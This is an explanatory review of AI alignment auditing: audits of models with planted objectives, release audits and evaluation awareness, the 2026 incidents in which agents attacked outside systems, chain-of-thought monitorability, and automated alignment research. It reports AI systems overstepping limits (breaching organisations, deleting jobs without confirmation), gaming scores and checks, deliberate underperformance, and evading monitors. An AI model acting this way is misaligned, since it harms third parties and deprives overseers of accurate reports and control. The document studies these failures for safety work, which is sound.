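Auditors who have two versions of a model can also run both on the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other. Minder and others found that amplifying the average difference and adding it to a model's activations often brought out a planted habit, even on unrelated prompts. Two other tools turn activations or differences into words. The logit lens shows which tokens they would favour if they came from the model's last layer. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

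### A shared dictionary for several models

Sparse autoencoders are laborious to use because each new model normally needs its own dictionary, whose features someone then has to interpret. Wu and Che trained one dictionary on four models at once. To audit a fifth, they fitted only a new set of directions for the existing features, then trained a small autoencoder on whatever those features failed to reproduce:

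remainder = h − D_new × z_shared

An objective that exists only in the fifth model should show up in this remainder, where it doesn't compete with features that all the models share.

To test this, Wu and Che planted three objectives in versions of Mistral and Qwen: promoting an invented dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's astronomy, and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. Subtracting the leading features during generation reduced the planted behaviour from 100% to 0% of answers, though they caution that this can make answers generic.

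On Mistral, the best relevant feature ranked 12th with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 9th with one trained jointly on two models. That difference would matter little to an auditor who reads the top 20 features. The jointly trained autoencoder is more useful for the work it saves, since it needs no retraining.

The ranking also compared answers in which the model pursued the objective with answers in which it didn't, so the experimenters already knew how to bring out the behaviour, which a real auditor might not. The method can explain a suspicious pattern, but this test doesn't show that it would find one nobody suspected. Nor can the method flag a flaw that every model in the reference group has.

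### Which tools help an auditing agent

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the same audit with different tools. Its 56 models, based on Llama 3.3 70B, cover 14 hidden behaviours. One model always flatters the user, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Others invent citations about AI safety, or write code that passes the tests for an impossible problem and present it as a solution.

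Each behaviour appears in four models. Two learned it from conversations that demonstrate it, and two from fictional documents that describe it. Within each pair, one model received weaker training against confessing and the other stronger training.

The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each combination of model and tool 16 times. The table gives the overall success rates for several tools.

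| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user role or prefilling, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| User role, with a second model writing many prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing many prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
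| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three techniques were the best in the benchmark when a second model wrote the prompts, but useless when the agent had to write them itself. The agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. When it used prefilling, it often supplied words the audited model would probably have written anyway.

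Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer. The gap has other causes too. The honesty tool led models to falsely confess to misbehaviour, and the agent followed these leads. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent asked the model about a third as many questions of its own. For the model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding.

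Sometimes a tool greatly improved the agent's success rate. One model, trained on documents and weakly trained against confessing, was biased against AI regulation. The agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder, but in 14 with activation oracles and 15 by prefilling with a second model.

Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the tools that read the model's internals helped uncover this. When auditors had the model write the user's messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditing agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies.

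How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models trained on documents with the weaker training against confessing. For models trained on demonstrations with the stronger training, the rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. With text completion, the agent succeeded in over 80% of audits of models trained on documents, probably because continuing a document resembles their training. A model that picks up a habit from rewards would not have been trained on such documents.

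It is hard to estimate from these rates how often a real audit would catch a problem. Ten guesses is generous, because an auditor who reports nine false problems along with one real one leaves the developer a lot to check. The agent also knew that every model had a planted behaviour. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents might narrow the gap between having a tool and using it well.

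Some planted behaviours may also be too weak for a fair test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B did. Only seven passed.

### Training a model to report on itself

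Asking a model about its goals would be the easiest way to audit it if the model answered honestly. Li and colleagues tried to make GPT-4.1 do so by training it to be honest about something much simpler, whether its own answers were true. They wrote 385 school-level questions and trained the model to answer each one correctly in one conversation and wrongly in another. In both, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model learned to reply honestly.

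The researchers tested the model on long tasks with a hidden objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, or sharing the user's location with an outside address. They instructed the model to keep the objective secret, and afterwards asked whether it had one.

The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a planted objective, so its F1 score for detection was 0. After being trained to admit errors about school subjects, the model scored 0.98. It also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task, while the original revealed none. It is surprising that this training carried over so far.

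The training worked much less well when the researchers supplied the wrong answers and trained the model only to admit them. The model then revealed no details. The admissions also had to match what the model believed. On hard questions that it consistently got wrong, training it to give factually correct admissions removed most of the benefit.

GPT-4.1 may have confessed partly because the training also made it less obedient to its developer. When a user's instructions conflicted with the developer's, it followed the developer's in 61% of cases, down from 72% before the training. Keeping the objective secret was one such developer instruction. Li and colleagues think the drop in obedience contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause.

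A bigger limitation is that the hidden objectives were written in the model's instructions, where it could read them. A model that acquired a goal through training may be unable to describe it. Researchers should therefore test the method on models like those in AuditBench before using it to look for goals that arose in training.

Li and colleagues also left the original model unchanged and asked the trained copy about the original's transcripts. Detection was slightly worse and the copy revealed fewer details, but the copy still did far better than the original. This version suits validation better because it doesn't alter the model under audit.

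### Models that underperform on purpose

A model might also hide an ability, for example by doing badly on a test of dangerous skills so that its developer releases it with fewer safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, tested whether auditors could notice this in a game between two teams of three or four people. One team prepared five models, some of which did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. The other models hid no abilities, but could have odd habits that might look suspicious.

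The auditors had 160 person-hours to study conversations, try different prompts and read activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one underperforming model and wrongly flagging all three sound ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

Five models are too few to establish a detection rate. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19% of the time. The false accusations are still informative, because neither AuditBench nor the earlier game with four teams could have revealed them.

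Training on one correct example from the relevant test restored the full performance of every underperforming model. It sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train on such examples before measuring a model's abilities, whether or not they suspect deliberate underperformance. This requires a test with clear correct answers, and a model that underperforms because of a goal of its own may be harder to restore than a password-locked one.

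In general, audits become less reliable when the audited model, or whoever trained it, works against the auditors.

### How the planted model was made

Audits of models with planted objectives are useful only if those objectives resemble ones that arise by accident. The large differences within AuditBench suggest that the training recipe matters, but the behaviours there also varied in strength, and stronger behaviours are easier to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of recipe and strength in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training recipes, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

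The tools' results still varied widely. In the most realistic recipe, the researchers built the quirk into data from the model's original post-training instead of adding a separate round of training at the end. Activation oracles and amplified differences almost always had their worst or second-worst results on models trained this way. The other recipes had no consistent ranking across quirks, tools and base models. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the variation.

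The researchers then trained 96 more models on the outputs of the models with planted quirks. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of cases in these models, compared with 41.1% in the directly trained ones. One possible reason is that the original training data had an unnatural style, which left traces that the tools detected. If so, the tools sometimes succeeded in the past by detecting unusual training rather than the quirk itself.

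All of these models had only about a billion parameters, and nobody knows which method of planting an objective best imitates how a leading model acquires a goal during ordinary training. A tool's success on models made with one method is little evidence of how it would do on models made with another. This objection applies to the evidence for the shared dictionary, because Wu and Che planted all their objectives by adding small sets of weights.

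### Damaged models

A model with a planted objective can also mislead researchers by being a worse model in general. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined models from earlier studies and found that many had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation or reason naturally. One kept repeating itself in ordinary chat, although it showed its planted quirk as often as a less degraded model did.

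Among 19 of the models with cake, food and submarine quirks, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). This complicates the finding that realistic training makes quirks harder to find. A tool can seem less effective than it is when the model has lost general knowledge, and more effective when the training data is unnatural. The net effect may differ between tools.

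Wang and colleagues also built a set of medical models with planted flaws that a hospital might plausibly encounter. The flaws are diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women, treating young patients too aggressively, and giving Asian patients low doses. An auditing agent found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. Among models with the racial bias, those that retained more medical knowledge tended to show clearer signs of the bias in their internals (correlation 0.49). Among models with the gender bias, those that retained better conversation skills tended to show weaker signs (−0.40). The study doesn't establish what causes either pattern.

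Without internal tools, the agent found mostly biases that the models mentioned in their own reasoning, and its success correlated strongly with how often they mentioned them (0.79).

### Models that don't explain themselves

If a model will state its real reasons when asked, auditors don't need to look inside it, and a tool tested on it may get credit for finding what they could have learned by asking. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. For example, a model might be given ten facts about a car and have to decide whether to buy it, using a rule that depended on only one to four of them. Some models learned to explain their rule accurately, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation.

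An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the others. The table shows its accuracy, with 90% intervals of about two points either way.

| Extra information | No explanation trained | Accurate explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
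| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when the model was honest and did slight harm when it wasn't. The only internal tools that consistently helped were gradients, which measure how much the decision would change if a fact in the input changed slightly, and relevance patching, a related method. The gain was modest. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens did not reliably help.

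The likely reason is that they measured what the model was representing rather than what affected its output. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule explained about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores but only 2% in the logit lens's. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on which fact it was. An auditor of the drug analysis would have the same trouble with a tool that shows the model is representing "left early" but not whether this affects which patients it drops.

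Damage to the models' general abilities may account for some of these poor results. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models with a gentler method, and the logit lens improved most on those that regained the most general ability. But gradients worked on the original models despite the damage, and an AI agent that spent about 25 hours trying to improve on relevance patching gained only one or two points. Zhong and colleagues tested the tools on an easier task than most audits, because the rules were short and every relevant fact had a label.

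Internal tools are most useful to auditors who can compare a model with a version that lacks the objective. Szablewski and colleagues note that many leading models have no natural counterpart of this kind. A developer could use a checkpoint saved before the last stage of training, though outside auditors may not have access to one. But the comparison would show everything the model learned in that stage, which would include thousands of changes, most of them intended.

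## Auditing models before release

When a developer audits a model before release, it mainly tests how the model behaves in thousands of invented situations. Researchers also study the model's written reasoning and internals for signs that it would behave differently in other situations. Because nobody has deliberately planted an objective in the model, they have no known answer to check their findings against.

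### How an automated audit works

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a safety report that accompanied the model's release in July, describes the procedure:

1. Researchers write short descriptions of about 1,600 scenarios. Some give the model an opportunity to misbehave, some involve a user who wants help with something harmful, and others are routine.
2. An auditing model sets up each scenario. It writes the model's instructions, plays the user, and either invents the results of the model's actions or connects it to an isolated computer. It can also rewind a conversation and try something else.
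3. The target model acts.
4. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it on several dozen dimensions, such as deceiving the user or ignoring explicit constraints.
5. Anthropic runs each scenario twice and averages the scores over about 3,200 sessions.
6. Experts read hundreds of transcripts, and interpretability researchers check whether the model recognized that it was being tested.

The judge scores every transcript on almost every dimension, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for political propaganda. The averages therefore depend on the mix of scenarios, and Anthropic considers them useful mainly for comparing models. They don't show how often a model will misbehave in use.

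Rare misbehaviour is also easy to miss. If a model misbehaves in one session out of 10,000, an audit of 3,200 sessions has only a 27% chance of catching it. If the audit finds nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about 940 cases per million sessions (with 95% confidence). Auditors can improve their chances by choosing scenarios likely to provoke misbehaviour, but this makes it harder to estimate how often the problem would occur in ordinary use.

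In the Opus 5 audit, the auditing models and the judge all came from Anthropic, so they may share blind spots with the target. Anthropic also used another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the findings with internal discussions. According to Mythos 5's review, the draft didn't discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, and it understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic revised the draft and acknowledged both gaps.

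### The scores since 2025

Leike calls automated auditing the best available measure of alignment, although a very imperfect one. In *Alignment is not solved*, he writes that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much more aligned than the Claude 4 models released that May, and that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5.

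Progress was less steady after that. Anthropic found Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly behind the earlier Mythos Preview. Opus 5 then got the best overall scores of any Claude model. It cooperated less with misuse than any other model tested and was less reckless with tools, but it ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8 and slightly more often than Mythos 5. In one session, the instructions required fresh confirmation from the user before any deletion. Opus 5 restated the rule in its reasoning, but treated an earlier request to "clean up the batch" as sufficient and deleted 120 jobs.

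Evidence from outside the audit was mostly reassuring too. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Opus 5, it found that the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses checked, and that it did so to complete the user's task rather than to pursue a separate goal. A review of about 1.5 million training episodes found no clear sign of unexpected goals, but many cases in which the model presented a guess as the result of careful analysis.

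The audit is not a fully independent test. Anthropic says it avoids using the audit's prompts and detailed scenario designs in training, but Leike says the scores have helped guide the company's work on making models more aligned. This makes validation less separate from training than Leike had wanted.

Results like these have made some researchers much more optimistic. David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, however, expects many current methods to break down once models are far more capable than people. Leike compares aligning models whose actions people can't understand to improving a score on a test that developers can't look at and don't fully trust.

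### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its audit scores will make it look better behaved than it is. Researchers can count how often the model mentions being tested in its written reasoning, or suppress the internal activity that represents this suspicion and see whether its behaviour changes.

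Anthropic used methods that work on a model's internals to estimate how much evaluation awareness affected the model's scores. For Opus 4.5, it also found and removed a training dataset that caused much of this awareness. The final model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. If awareness had been hiding a lot of misbehaviour, the scores should have got worse, so Leike concludes that awareness explains little of the progress in 2025. Removing the dataset was not the only change to the model, which weakens this conclusion.

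Anthropic found that suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers, according to a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Other results changed little.

How often a model mentions being tested has since become harder to interpret. Opus 4.8 did so more often than other recent models, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, though one set of audit results suggested the opposite. Opus 5 did so less often, and Anthropic doesn't know why. It may be less suspicious, or it may just write its suspicions down less often.

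Some evidence supports the second explanation. While Opus 5 checked expense claims, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder to turn the model's activations into short descriptions. Two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. In its written reasoning, the model planned to include both and mention the overlap. The descriptions at that point included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report counted the receipt twice and did not mention the overlap.

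The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same models in a simulated AI company. In one test, AISI gave a model a transcript in which the model had already begun to sabotage safety research, and checked whether it would continue. In another, AISI asked the model to tell real sessions from imitations.

| Model | Told real sessions from imitations | Continued the sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 72% | 0.8% |
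| Mythos Preview | 84% | 1.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 86% | 0.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 88% | 13.6% |
| Opus 5 | 95% | 0.1% |

Opus 5 was the best at recognizing imitations of real use and behaved best, which makes its good behaviour harder to trust. But Mythos 5 was almost as good at recognizing them and behaved worst, so awareness alone can't explain the results. AISI says it can't be confident that good performance on its tests is representative of how models behave in real use.

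### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than stealing the answers.

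That motive resembles reward hacking more than a plan to escape human control, but Hugging Face was still attacked. A model that behaves like this could pass an audit that tests only for hidden long-term goals.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from developers other than OpenAI had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going beyond their task. Evaluation awareness can therefore also make behaviour worse, because a model that treats its environment as simulated may act with less restraint. Suppressing this awareness in an audit would not reveal the problem, since the danger arises when a model mistakes a real environment for a test.

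Developers had not measured some of the relevant behaviour well. The Opus 5 audit had little coverage of groups of agents. OpenAI did not develop a test of whether models attack systems outside their task until after the Hugging Face incident, and it is still developing tests of communication between agents. When it examined GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning on similar problems, it found speculation about other agents and how to contact them in 43% of the sampled attempts, which suggests that the tendency was easy to detect.

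OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident. This is some reassurance about customers' use of the models, but an audit just before release can still come too late, because models can do damage while they are being trained or tested, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the released version. OpenAI now requires a model based on GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it, and monitors all internal use of the model with tools.

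### GPT-6 Astra's results

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released in September, with GPT-5.6 Sol on several new tests:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a refusal by an automated safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system during very hard cybersecurity tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
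| Followed improper instructions on a message board for agents | 52% | 0% |
| Received a flag for serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI created the first two tests after it finished training Astra. It says it did not build training tasks to target the third, although training penalized cheating and unauthorized actions elsewhere. The improvements are therefore reasonable evidence that Astra's better conduct carries over to new situations.

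However, AISI got worse results from a different simulation of hard cybersecurity tasks, in which Astra appeared to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, but in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its behaviour.

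In later results reported by The Next Web, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This reverses the order in OpenAI's own tests. A developer that ran only one of these tests could misjudge which model was safer.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to examine Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo therefore doesn't consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way.

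OpenAI has since shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reports that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Audits can evidently affect release decisions, even if a good result is hard to interpret.

### Written reasoning as evidence

A reasoning model writes out its thoughts, called a chain of thought, before it acts. Developers use other models to monitor this text because it can show whether a bad result was deliberate. Several OpenAI researchers co-authored a 2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

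Astra's written reasoning is a less reliable guide than that of earlier models. OpenAI found that this reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information and that Astra could control it much better. Forkast reports that a measure of this control rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra. Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. When researchers told it to do badly on a test without getting caught, it could evade monitors designed to detect that behavior.

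OpenAI tested monitors that saw only the model's reasoning, only its actions, or both. It uses the combined version in practice. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* notes that this version also became significantly less effective for most output lengths. Many destructive actions are obvious without the reasoning, but deliberately poor research can look like an honest mistake.

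This also weakens one of Astra's best results. In the simulated coding work, OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning and found 34 serious cases for Astra, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, in 54,218 tasks. The count could have fallen by about as much if Astra had misbehaved just as often as Sol but revealed it in its reasoning half as often. The improvement remained when OpenAI left out tasks where either model mentioned a test, but that check was for evaluation awareness and does not rule out less revealing reasoning. A better check would have people grade a sample of both models' actions without seeing the reasoning.

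The cause of the increase in control is uncertain. Astra uses a looped architecture, which runs text through some of the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation between written words. OpenAI is "quite confident" that this architecture didn't cause the increase. It also thinks it did not directly train the model on the content of its reasoning. It has found that greater control correlates with the ability to work without written reasoning, but it has not found out why. According to Fortune (2026), safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about a precedent that could lead other companies to build models with completely opaque reasoning.

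OpenAI says its main protection is the model's alignment, with monitoring as an additional layer. But some of the evidence that the model was aligned came from monitoring, so the two protections are not independent. Transformer quotes OpenAI as saying that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

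### How far interpretability gets

Interpretability is the obvious candidate for auditing models because it doesn't depend on their written output, but its practical record is mixed. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests. The team then gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. It later argued for choosing methods by how well they solve practical safety problems, instead of trying to explain a whole network.

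Auditors can also use probes to look for deception. In 2025, Apollo Research trained one on examples of honest and dishonest statements. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught at least 95% of the deceptive responses in its tests. But deception may be very rare in real use. If 100 responses in a million were deceptive, the probe would catch about 95 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be real. It could help people choose which transcripts to read, but it couldn't establish that a model is honest.

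To answer whether a model is aligned, auditors would need four things:

| Requirement | Current state | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of what they are looking for | Developers define dozens of bad behaviours, but there is no agreed description of a misaligned goal inside a model | Partly |
| Coverage of the whole model | Audits sample situations, and internal tools examine selected transcripts | No |
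| A known miss rate | Researchers have measured it for planted objectives, but not for goals that arise in ordinary training | No |
| Grounds for saying that nothing is there | Developers argue that the model isn't capable enough to hide a dangerous goal | Partly, for current models |

The lack of a definition already causes trouble. In one session, Opus 5 worked around a rule that blocked it from deleting database rows. Its activations suggested that it believed the user had approved the deletion, although the user had not. The description of the activations doesn't show whether this was an honest mistake or a convenient excuse, and the two call for different remedies.

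How auditors choose what to examine limits what an audit can find. Anthropic used its natural language autoencoder mostly on an early version of Opus 5 and on transcripts that other monitors had already flagged. Examining flagged transcripts can explain suspicious behaviour, but it is unlikely to find a problem that left no suspicious transcript.

Developers could estimate the miss rate of their release audits by including models with planted objectives without telling the auditors which ones they are. The estimate would be rough, because detection rates depend heavily on how researchers plant the objective.

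The best existing argument that a model has no hidden misalignment is indirect. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 combines the company's prior expectations and the results of its alignment assessment with the claim that the model could not undermine that assessment. To gather evidence on that last claim, researchers instruct a model to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that can read its reasoning. Opus 5 succeeded in about 4% to 5% of attempts on one benchmark and under 1% on another.

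This argument gets weaker as models improve. Mythos Preview did much better than Opus 5 on both benchmarks, and Anthropic says it could no longer trust behavioural evidence about a model's alignment if the model became too good at such tasks.

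## Handing alignment research to AI systems

The 2023 plan depended on building an automated alignment researcher. In 2026, AI agents that propose, run and analyse their own experiments did better than human researchers on two alignment tasks, both of which gave the agents an automatic score for every idea they tried. The agents did much worse on open-ended questions without such a score.

### Nine agents on one problem

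In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to raise the performance gap recovered (PGR) in weak-to-strong training, with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion. The models' main task was to predict which of two chatbot responses was better.

The experiment, which Anthropic published in April 2026, ran as follows:

1. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each received a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data.
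2. Each agent proposed methods, wrote code and trained models on an isolated computer that held no correct answers.
3. It sent its predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR. The agents could do this as often as they liked.
4. The agents shared their findings and code with each other.

Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour.

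The agents worked for about 800 hours in total, roughly seven times the 112 hours that two people would work in seven eight-hour days. The researchers were also tuning known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. But hiring people for 800 hours would normally cost much more than $18,000, so the result is still impressive for a problem of this kind.

One of the discovered methods, which the researchers call overlap density, reached a PGR of 0.75. It keeps only the labels that fit the student's own picture of the data:

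1. Run every training example through the untrained student and record its activations. Examples that the student represents similarly are neighbours.
2. Check whether a simple classifier, trained on other examples, can predict the teacher's label from these activations.
3. Count how many of the example's neighbours have the same label. If nine out of ten do, the label is probably not a random mistake.
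4. Give extra credit to examples with many close neighbours, and to those where the teacher is fairly sure but not certain (around 89%).
5. Add up the four scores, keep the best half of the examples with both labels equally represented, and train the student on those.

This approach builds on the earlier finding that a student that already represents the right answers can outperform its teacher. The approach would fail if the teacher's mistakes followed a pattern that the student also represents, because the mistaken labels would look consistent too.

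### Where the April results fell short

The researchers then tried two of the methods on new tasks, judging mathematics solutions and code. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline for code. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's judgments before training, which were much weaker for code.

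A trial at production scale was less successful. The researchers used one of the agents' methods to train Claude Sonnet 4 on data about which responses are more helpful, and the score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The method estimates how often the teacher is wrong and corrects its labels using the larger model's preferences. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct much. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report, it was one with a PGR of 0.78.

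Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured the preferences too crudely, by asking the model for a one-letter answer with no reasoning. They may be right, and one trial of one method is weak evidence about the others. But the agents' methods tended to exploit features of the models and datasets the agents worked with, so there is no strong reason to expect a PGR of 0.97 on other models or datasets.

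The agents also exploited the scoring. They found patterns in the data that revealed answers without any help from the teacher, kept models that had scored well by luck, and used the server's responses to work out some of the hidden answers. None of the researchers had predicted these exploits, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely low, around 10 over hundreds of hours.

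Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that cheated. But the agents had received so many scores on the test data that it was no longer an independent test, so the results on mathematics and code are better evidence than the 0.97.

### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in a small model. For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents had up to 48 hours to find a training method that worked. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

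The researchers tightened the rules after the first experiment. Agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. They had to write a short paper describing each method before they saw its result. Another model read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the researchers scored a method by the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any fraction is zero, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0, although the ordinary average would be 53%. The researchers also disqualified a method, in effect scoring it 0, if it clearly damaged the model's performance on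 tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

The table shows the best result for each failure. The last column shows how long the agents took to beat the best idea from a group of human researchers, who covered seven of the ten failures.

| Failure | Gap closed | Hours to beat the best human idea |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 0.0 |
| Deception | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | 2.8 |
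| Jailbreaks | 67% | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 60% | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | No human ideas |
| Power seeking | 41% | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | 40% | No human ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | No human ideas |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 7.4 |

The improvements carried over to other tests. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers then used that benchmark to choose one method per failure. The chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced almost every failure in automated Petri audits, which were not used to choose the methods. Methods developed against only one benchmark did not generalize, so the variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered.

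This is stronger evidence than the April result because the researchers kept the later tests separate from the search. However, Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Judging by the monitor's flags, cheating was less of a problem than in April. The monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly for resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope that it would score higher by chance. None of the flagged methods was among those reported as best.

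### The comparison with 28 researchers

The human ideas came from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the experimenters then implemented and scored. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average.

The agents could learn from every score, while the people submitted an idea without seeing how it performed. This was a severe handicap because an idea that failed on even one benchmark scored zero overall. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero. Some of the researchers might have fixed their ideas with one round of feedback.

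The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts per failure. If 150 methods were equally good and random error moved each score by about 3 points, the best would appear about 8 points better than it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the comparison as a direct one. They see it as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

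Anthropic's announcement of 28 August 2026, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures*, makes the difference look larger. It reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%, but this compares the agents' best method with the average human idea. The agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human one.

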